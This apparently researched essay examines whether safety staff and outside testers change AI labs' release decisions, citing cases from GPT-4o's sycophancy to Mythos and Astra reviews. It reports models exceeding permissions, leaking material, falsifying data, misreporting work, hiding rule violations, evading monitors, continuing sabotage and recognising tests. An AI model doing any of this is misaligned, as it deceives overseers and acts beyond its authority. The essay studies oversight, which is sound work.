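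After the launch, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that mission creep, where a model does more than the user asked, was common and that most of the feedback was negative. Mission creep resembles the scope problem Jain had described. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models nice to work with.

GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than either model OpenAI released, in which case the company applied a consistent standard that GPT-6.2 Astra met. Alternatively, OpenAI may have relaxed the standard once the pressure of September eased, or decided that more monitoring could make up for the remaining faults. Comparable scores for all three models would settle the question. Without them, the case shows that alignment findings can stop a release, but not that they set a standard for the next one.

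### Anthropic's delay to its next model

In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, but would continue smaller-scale research. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text.

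Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which removes the rival explanation that complicates the Astra case. But he did not cite a particular finding by the alignment team. The delay could have resulted from months of internal argument by safety staff. It could equally reflect Amodei's own views, as he had been calling for the industry to slow down since at least September.

The delay was a change of direction for Anthropic. In February, when it withdrew its earlier pledge to pause, the company argued that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals continued, according to The Next Web. By late summer the major developers had all signed a letter about the pace of frontier AI development, so Anthropic may have expected others to slow down too. It had listed its shares weeks before the delay, amid accusations that it was retreating from its safety commitments.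 A modest delay was an easy way to answer those critics, though shareholders could now see the company losing time to its competitors.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of its length. Continued research at Anthropic and work at other companies would plausibly make up most of the lost time. The estimate measures how much the delay slows AI, so it doesn't show whether staff persuaded Anthropic to delay. It also leaves out whatever Anthropic fixes during the delay, although making those fixes was the stated purpose.

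Anthropic made two other changes at the same time. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause suggests that someone at the company tested the filters and found them inadequate. It will end when the staff who build the filters improve them enough, so the same people may be responsible for both the delay and the eventual releases.

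### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI also shelved a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, which would have allowed sexual conversations with adult users, after both staff and investors objected. The objections were about how people would use a product that worked as intended, so the case has little to do with whether models obey their developers. It is still useful because staff and investors have very different powers but wanted the same thing.

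Investors can make it harder for a company to raise money, so their objections alone might have been enough to change the decision. In that case, the staff made no difference to the outcome. But investors may have become worried because of what staff were saying, in which case the staff had more influence than you could tell from a list of objectors.

### Which cases show an effect most clearly

The cases below are ranked by how clearly each one shows that safety staff changed a decision, not by how much risk the decision removed.

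| Rank | Case | What staff found or said | What the company did | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its permissions and reported its work poorly | Withheld it; a successor followed in November | Recent incidents and political pressure |
| 2 | Claude Mythos Preview | It could find and exploit unknown software flaws | Gave it only to selected partners | Legal caution and limited computing power |
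| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | It might have Critical cyber capability | Paused some work, then released it with limits within four weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| 4 | Adult mode | Staff objected to the plan | Shelved it | Investors' objections |
| 5 | Anthropic's pretraining delay | No specific finding made public | Delayed by at least six weeks | Amodei's own views and public criticism |

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for faults in its alignment while continuing to release other models. This is the only case in which a company gave an alignment finding as its reason for stopping a particular release. The finding about Mythos Preview is better documented, and Anthropic's response fits it closely, but the finding concerned hacking, and Anthropic might have restricted such a model on legal advice.

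GPT-6 Astra would rank higher in the table if the Hugging Face breach had not happened a few weeks earlier. The limits on its hacking abilities were probably based on what testers found, but the training pause was mostly a response to the breach. Staff objected before the decision on adult mode, and Anthropic has not made even that much public about its own delay. Anthropic's alignment researchers may have argued for the delay for months, and an internal memo from before November showing this could move the case from the bottom of the table to the top.

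## Releases that went ahead despite internal warnings

Companies have also launched products over the doubts of their own staff. The best-documented cases happened between late 2022 and spring 2025 at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. An overruled warning doesn't prove that safety staff have no influence, since the warning may have been wrong or may have led executives to launch more carefully. The evidence that staff lacked influence is stronger if the warning was specific, reached the people who made the decision, and turned out to be right.

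### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release it. Later that year, the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

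The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI rewards a model's answers based on several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

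Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and safety. Experienced staff then talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those results mainly to track progress. It had no test for sycophancy in the release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

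#### What the testers said

Engineers had made many versions of the update, and one called HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But HH did badly in the vibe check. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. Its answers did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

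The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, and OpenAI admits that staff had been talking about the risk for a while. An executive could understandably overlook vague unease, but overlooking an explicit warning about sycophancy would be harder to excuse, since OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave discourages sycophancy.

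Whoever made the decision knew about the testers' doubts. OpenAI writes that it had to choose whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because the users who tried the model had liked it. Neither account names the person who decided, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Company leaders had also had a hint of trouble in March, when Altman and others received a stream of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked several of his deputies to look into it.

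The A/B test gave little evidence about whether HH was too flattering, because most people enjoy some flattery and users might well have preferred HH whether it was a better model or just a more flattering one. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and then relied on users' approval again to overrule the people who thought the model was too sycophantic.

#### What happened to users

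Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI had finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call".

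The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. But GG had also improved the model's maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by restoring an older version, so it made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

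The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March, before HH was released, and killed himself in April. HH was available for only a few days, so the decision to overrule Model Behavior can explain few of these cases. Going back to GG probably affected more people, but neither account describes an internal warning against it.

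#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was staff's impressions and the A/B tests looked good. Such a rule would have supported the testers whose concerns were overruled in April. The company also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models before launch.

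The models improved too. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI estimated that a later update reduced the rate of unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Stanford psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

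The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Still, the promise to block launches over bad behaviour may have had some effect. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited the kind of faults that its tests had mostly just tracked in April 2025.

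### GPT-4o's week of safety tests

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big opportunity to use the procedure it had announced for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. The testers finished them in one week, despite complaints from employees.

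OpenAI invited staff to a launch party for the model before testing began. One person complained that the company had planned the celebration before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

The company denied cutting corners. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said it had tested the model extensively and initially held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post anonymously that a week had been enough to complete them, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

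He also said that in April he had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the test results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI expected to have a model to launch whatever the results were. The testers could have changed which version the public received, but perhaps not the launch date.

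The plan depended on the testers finding any danger within the week and on someone having time to consider their findings. OpenAI had warned its new Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results. Advisers with a day or two to read complicated results will find it hard to do more than approve them, particularly when everyone else is preparing for a launch.

Many of the employees who complained expected the model to pass. If they were right, more testing time would not have changed this release, and the Post's investigation does not suggest that the tests missed a catastrophic danger. More weapons and hacking tests would not have prevented the sycophancy the following year either. The staff objected because OpenAI was treating its new procedure as an afterthought. A company that shortens its tests when it expects a model to pass could be wrong about that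 model, and it may also shorten them when the result is less certain.

The preparedness team's representative said he and his colleagues had told each other, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. The company has since written a fuller framework, which California law requires it to follow. In August 2026 it paused some work on Astra within a day of its testers' finding, though pausing was probably easier because it had not announced a launch date.

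### Google's Bard

Google reviewers recommended in writing against a launch, and people dispute what happened to their recommendation. Google had been slow to turn its AI research into a public chatbot. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and told staff to put generative AI into the company's main products within months. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Some of those workers said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new products.

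At a meeting that December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, suggested to her team of reviewers that they might have to compromise. Google scores its products' readiness in several categories. A product would still need 100% for child safety, but Gennai said that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

When Google asked employees to try its chatbot, Bard, one called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February 2023, an employee posted an internal message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. Two employees whose job was to review AI products also tried to stop the launch, according to a New York Times article quoted in Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose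 Speed Over Caution!*.

#### What Gennai did with the assessment

Bloomberg's sources said that in March, Gennai overruled her team's risk evaluation, which stated that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told The New York Times that she also removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the severity of the risks, according to the copy of the article on Communications Today. An anonymous former Google employee later made a similar allegation to Fox Business, in *Former Google employee*, but may have been one of the newspapers' sources, so the allegation adds little evidence.

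Gennai rejected this account. She told The New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the analysis. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

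If the newspapers' sources are right, a manager removed the most important part of the reviewers' advice before it reached senior leaders, who may never have seen that the reviewers opposed the launch. If Gennai is right, the leaders received a fuller list of risks, but the reviewers had no right to recommend against an experimental launch. That would give them less advisory authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can at least find safeguards insufficient. Publishing the original assessment and the version that Gennai passed on would show who is right.

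Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023. It said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the debates had a real but modest effect, since Google soon expanded Bard. The employees Bloomberg spoke to said Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if it was called an "experiment". Google could have had both motives.

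Competition with OpenAI and Microsoft is the obvious explanation for the timing of Bard's release. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, denied in court during the government's antitrust case that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft, but Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* described the denial as hard to believe, given the events of that February. Reid may have been right that Google had other reasons to launch, but its reviewers had been asked to lower their standards within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

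Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, and Google DeepMind now has a safety framework with defined danger levels. Shah says it won't launch a model whose results are bad enough, which is a much firmer rule than the one Gennai's reviewers worked under. Outsiders still have trouble checking whether the rule is followed. In April 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that the company had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert found the report "meager". When a report comes out late, the public can't tell at launch whether anyone inside objected.

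### Microsoft's test in India

By several accounts, Microsoft released a new model to users before the people responsible for reviewing it had approved it. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI had created the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which would review models that reached defined levels of capability before their first release. Microsoft said in 2023 that GPT-4 was among the models that had gone through this process.

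In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot for its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the chatbot contained a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

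Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this at the time. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Microsoft reportedly withdrew that denial later.

Kokotajlo was repeating what he had heard, but his account matches the one from OpenAI's former board on the main point. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts. According to Hagey, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. In winter 2022, he had also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey and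 Kokotajlo may have relied on some of the same people, so their accounts may not be fully independent.

#### The warnings about Bing

Microsoft had other warnings, both from employees and from users in India. About ten months before Google launched Bard, ethicists and other employees raised concerns in several documents about the technology behind a planned chatbot, according to Picciano's extract from The New York Times. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that users there had documented similar problems with the chatbot from November 2022.

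Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 despite warnings. Within days, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. According to Semafor, the company did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India.

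Microsoft publicly justified the early release by saying that some faults appear only in use. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." This is a reasonable argument for a small trial, and the Indian trial did expose Bing's strange behaviour. But a trial protects later users only if the company acts on what it learns. Microsoft had about three months to fix the problem or shorten conversations, but it limited their length only after the wider launch.

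#### What OpenAI's leaders knew

In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission produced more testimony about the company's safety reviews. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony does not by itself establish that the model was released without a review.

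Other witnesses described directors who had too little information to oversee releases. Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication about the release, as Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but its verdict did not decide whether the safety board had done its job.

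In these accounts, the people responsible for oversight lacked timely or accurate information, a problem that better testing would not have fixed. A review board cannot object to a release in advance if it first hears about it from the public, and directors cannot enforce a safety process if the chief executive misreports its results. OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee has stronger rights than the directors had in 2022, but it still gets most of its information from management.

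### Which warnings become public

These cases became public because employees who had lost an argument talked to reporters, users noticed a fault, or a court made people testify. A researcher whose advice the company accepted has much less reason to talk to reporters, and the company may also prefer not to disclose that it almost released a dangerous product. Exceptions include the models that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly held back in 2026, but in those cases the companies could hope for some credit for their restraint.

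Some warnings that companies heeded become public only by accident, years later. In 2020, the AI companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The staff's objections may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described the debate in 2025 only because they were investigating a later failure.

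Internal caution may also have slowed Google's AI releases before 2022. Bloomberg found that the company's public commitment to ethics tended to come up when its engineers wondered why the releases had taken so long. Engineers also had trouble getting access to its most advanced models. If ethics reviewers were partly responsible, they helped delay a whole category of product for years. Nobody reported this because there was no launch to report, but the same reviewers were in the news when they failed to stop the release of Bard.

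If overruled warnings become public more often than accepted ones, the public record can greatly exaggerate how often executives overrule their staff. For example, suppose staff give 100 serious warnings and executives accept 80 of them. If half of the overruled warnings become public but only one in 40 of the accepted ones does, outsiders will hear of 10 overruled warnings and two accepted ones. They will conclude that executives overrule 83% of warnings, when the true figure is 20%. If executives at another company overruled 80 of 100 warnings, outsiders would hear of 40 overruled warnings and perhaps one accepted one, and would put the figure at about 98%. The two companies would look similar, although one accepts warnings four times as often. The total number of warnings would help outsiders distinguish them, but companies don't publish it.

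The record probably also exaggerates how often the warnings were right. Reporters investigated OpenAI's sycophantic update because it went wrong in front of millions of users. If testers had said that another update felt off and users had then been happy with it, reporters would have had little reason to cover the disagreement. The rushed tests of 2024 are unusual because they became news without any known harm to users.

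Many overruled warnings stay hidden. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the clause after a reporter exposed it. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still prevented them from raising their concerns publicly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised such letters for failing to connect general fears to specific dangers. Confidentiality may explain some of that vagueness, but outsiders still have little to check.

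Leaks also come more often from some companies than others. OpenAI has had far more than its share of lawsuits, public resignations and press attention, so its overruled warnings are more likely to become public. Observers of other companies sometimes have to guess. After Google and Microsoft had trouble with AI products in 2024, Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) commented that it was "hard to imagine" that nobody inside had argued for caution. Somebody may well have done so, but the comment is not evidence of it.

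The same problem arises with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that Grok has posted racist messages and produced sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. These harms show that xAI's safeguards failed, but not whether its staff had warned executives, had looked for the problem and missed it, or had never tested for it. A company that employs few people to look for such faults will have few overruled warnings to leak, so it could appear more careful than OpenAI if judged only by the number of leaked warnings.

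## How much a review before release can find

Safety staff can warn executives only about faults they have found, and they usually have to find them before a deadline. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each added an alignment check before internal deployment. Both also described worrying behaviour that their tests had missed.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let employees work with a new model snapshot as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. Claude Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that for 24 hours the company gave the first usable version only to a small group of testers and kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, where a model can act on a computer with little supervision.

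According to Anthropic's system card, staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick checks on Mythos Preview in parallel. They used an automated auditor to probe the model in simulated situations, and in one version of this check they suppressed the internal signals linked to suspecting a test. They gave it a week's worth of employees' real coding requests and monitored what it did. They also reviewed its recent behaviour in training, looked for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities, and measured how well it could reason without writing anything down. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

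The team combined the results into a recommendation to go ahead, which research leadership reviewed before Anthropic lifted the block. The team had found no evidence that Mythos Preview consistently pursued harmful goals of its own, and the model had refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, claiming steps it had not taken or submitting proofs it knew were wrong.

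The testers' role was advisory, and they advised going ahead, so the case doesn't show how research leaders would have responded to a warning. The direct effect on the decision was a one-day delay.

#### What the review missed

Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the model's most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when employees were using it under monitoring. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it shut down everyone else's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material publicly, against the user's wishes. In rare cases the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic writes that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them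 internally, and that such a surprise "sets a concerning precedent".

Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The automated auditor has trouble simulating the very long work sessions that worried the company most. Giving only a few people access to the model limited the damage it could do, but also the variety of tasks it was given. The short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Staff had seen the model cheat on some tasks in training, but could not tell whether it would do anything similar in real work.

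The behaviour was also so rare that a small sample would probably have missed it. Anthropic saw attempts to hide a rule violation in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If the rate were one in 100,000, the 2,300 simulated sessions in Anthropic's full audit would have had about a 2% chance of including a case. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 sessions. Auditors can improve these odds by building situations that tempt the model, but they have to guess which situations will. Employees can run into those situations just by using the model for their work.

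A longer review might have found more. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report, describes six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people. Major models come out every few months, so a company can't do that much work before each one without greatly delaying its releases. Anthropic instead plans to rehearse its tests on an earlier snapshot and run more of them inside the tools employees use. It has promised to repeat the review for future models.

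The review did not catch these problems before internal use, but Anthropic had six weeks to work on them before it announced the model, which it then gave only to selected partners. It changed the training several times in response to what it saw, and says the final version is greatly improved. Internal deployment therefore served as a test for the external release. Most of the risk was to the company's own systems, although some outside pilot users had also received earlier versions.

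According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. To find faults in such a model before it starts work, a company has to check it before internal use.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude from the 24-hour review that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. They would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, handling incidents, and requiring companies to reauthorise continued use repeatedly. This would give safety staff more chances to influence a decision, but later chances may be harder to use because employees or customers by then depend on the model, and withdrawing it disrupts their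 work.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar surprise with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) says the company gave some employees monitored access and then saw behaviour that its tests had not captured. In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model also submitted them to a public website, because the benchmark's instructions called for that. Unlike earlier models, it kept trying when it met an obstacle.

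OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. When staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in several weeks.

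This is good evidence that an alignment finding can change a decision about internal use, but the finding came from monitoring, after the model had passed review. OpenAI concludes that the experience supports releasing models gradually and learning from use. That approach works best when a company can undo what the model does. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but several people had already read it and used the method in their own entries. The leak was harmless, but a leaked password or customer file would have been just as hard to take back.

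By September, OpenAI's Astra models had to pass "blocking alignment evaluations" and then go through a period of restricted use before employees could use them widely as coding agents, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions the process briefly and gives no pass mark, so readers can't judge how hard the evaluations are to pass.

OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework required safeguards inside the company because of Astra's hacking abilities and its ability to act on its own. Alignment staff appear to have gained a check on internal use partly because another team found that Astra had crossed a written threshold.

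### Advice from outside testers

AI companies also let outside organisations test some models before release. These testers have fewer conflicts of interest than employees, but the company decides which version they test, how long they have, and whether to follow their advice.

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either inside or outside the company, because it had found so much scheming and deception in testing. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version that May. In the system card, Anthropic explained that the early snapshot had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that the company had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic might not have released such an early snapshot even without Apollo's warning. A warning about the version Anthropic was about to ship would have been a stronger test of Apollo's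 influence.

Outside testers often have little time. In 2025, METR had three weeks to test an earlier snapshot of OpenAI's o3. That spring, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Employees had already complained about reduced testing time for GPT-4o. A short test can still expose a common fault, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result or repeat the test after a fix.

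#### Access to the models of 2026

Apollo had even less time with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave it three days with a nearly final version, and on two of those days it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. In a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

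Apollo did not find this seemingly large improvement reassuring. Astra often suspected that it was being tested, and the time for testing was very short, so Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. OpenAI published this caveat in the system card and released the model without waiting for more tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake, although everything was simulated. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute found no cases in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without prompting.

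These results complicate one of OpenAI's main reasons for releasing Astra, which was that the model never attacked a forbidden target in OpenAI's own test. The institute, which is outside the company, tested a different situation and got a different result. But it was unsure what that result meant, because Astra sometimes noticed that the surroundings were fake. OpenAI published the findings in the system card released with the model, and does not say there whether they changed the terms of the launch.

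With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, outsiders had difficulty measuring what the model could do. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version during a limited period in March 2026, when Anthropic's employees were already using the model. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time, but the uncertainty ranged from 8.5 to 55 hours. An executive deciding how much freedom to give the model would want to know whether the true figure was closer to 8.5 or 55.

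Even when outside testers have enough time, testing an early version of a model can mislead them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's estimate is therefore more likely to overstate the released model's ability than to understate it, but later training could have made the model's behaviour better or worse.

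#### When the company chooses its advisers

Outside tests sometimes find problems that matter for later models. The UK AI Security Institute gave models a record of work in which an AI had already begun to sabotage research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute warns that its tests cover a limited range of behaviour and that models increasingly recognise them, so Opus 4.7's improvement may be smaller than it looks.

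Anthropic writes in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. However, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company released the model without sending it to the institute, which it had not done before. Other outside evaluators did test the model. METR examined its ability to automate AI research, and another partner saw it read files outside its test environment, which Anthropic rated as a minor incident. Still, an outside evaluator has little power to delay a launch if the company can choose not to use it.

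Outsiders may get better access after something goes wrong. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests in 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access for an independent investigation, including to records from outside the period of the incidents. That access may help METR advise on the next model, but it came too late to inform decisions about the models involved.

### Models that suspect a test

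A test before release is useful only if the model behaves much the same way in real use. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, a good result may reflect the testing conditions more than the model's usual behaviour. Researchers look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning and, when they have access, in its internal activity.

Newer models have been showing such signs in a growing share of tests. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Apollo and OpenAI also found higher rates for Astra than for earlier OpenAI models.

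| Model | Test | What researchers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs that suspecting a test shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same | Same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | Same | 36% |
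| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same | Same | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | Written reasoning that mentioned a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | Same | 41.1%, or 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning that mentioned a test | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | Same | 9.6% |

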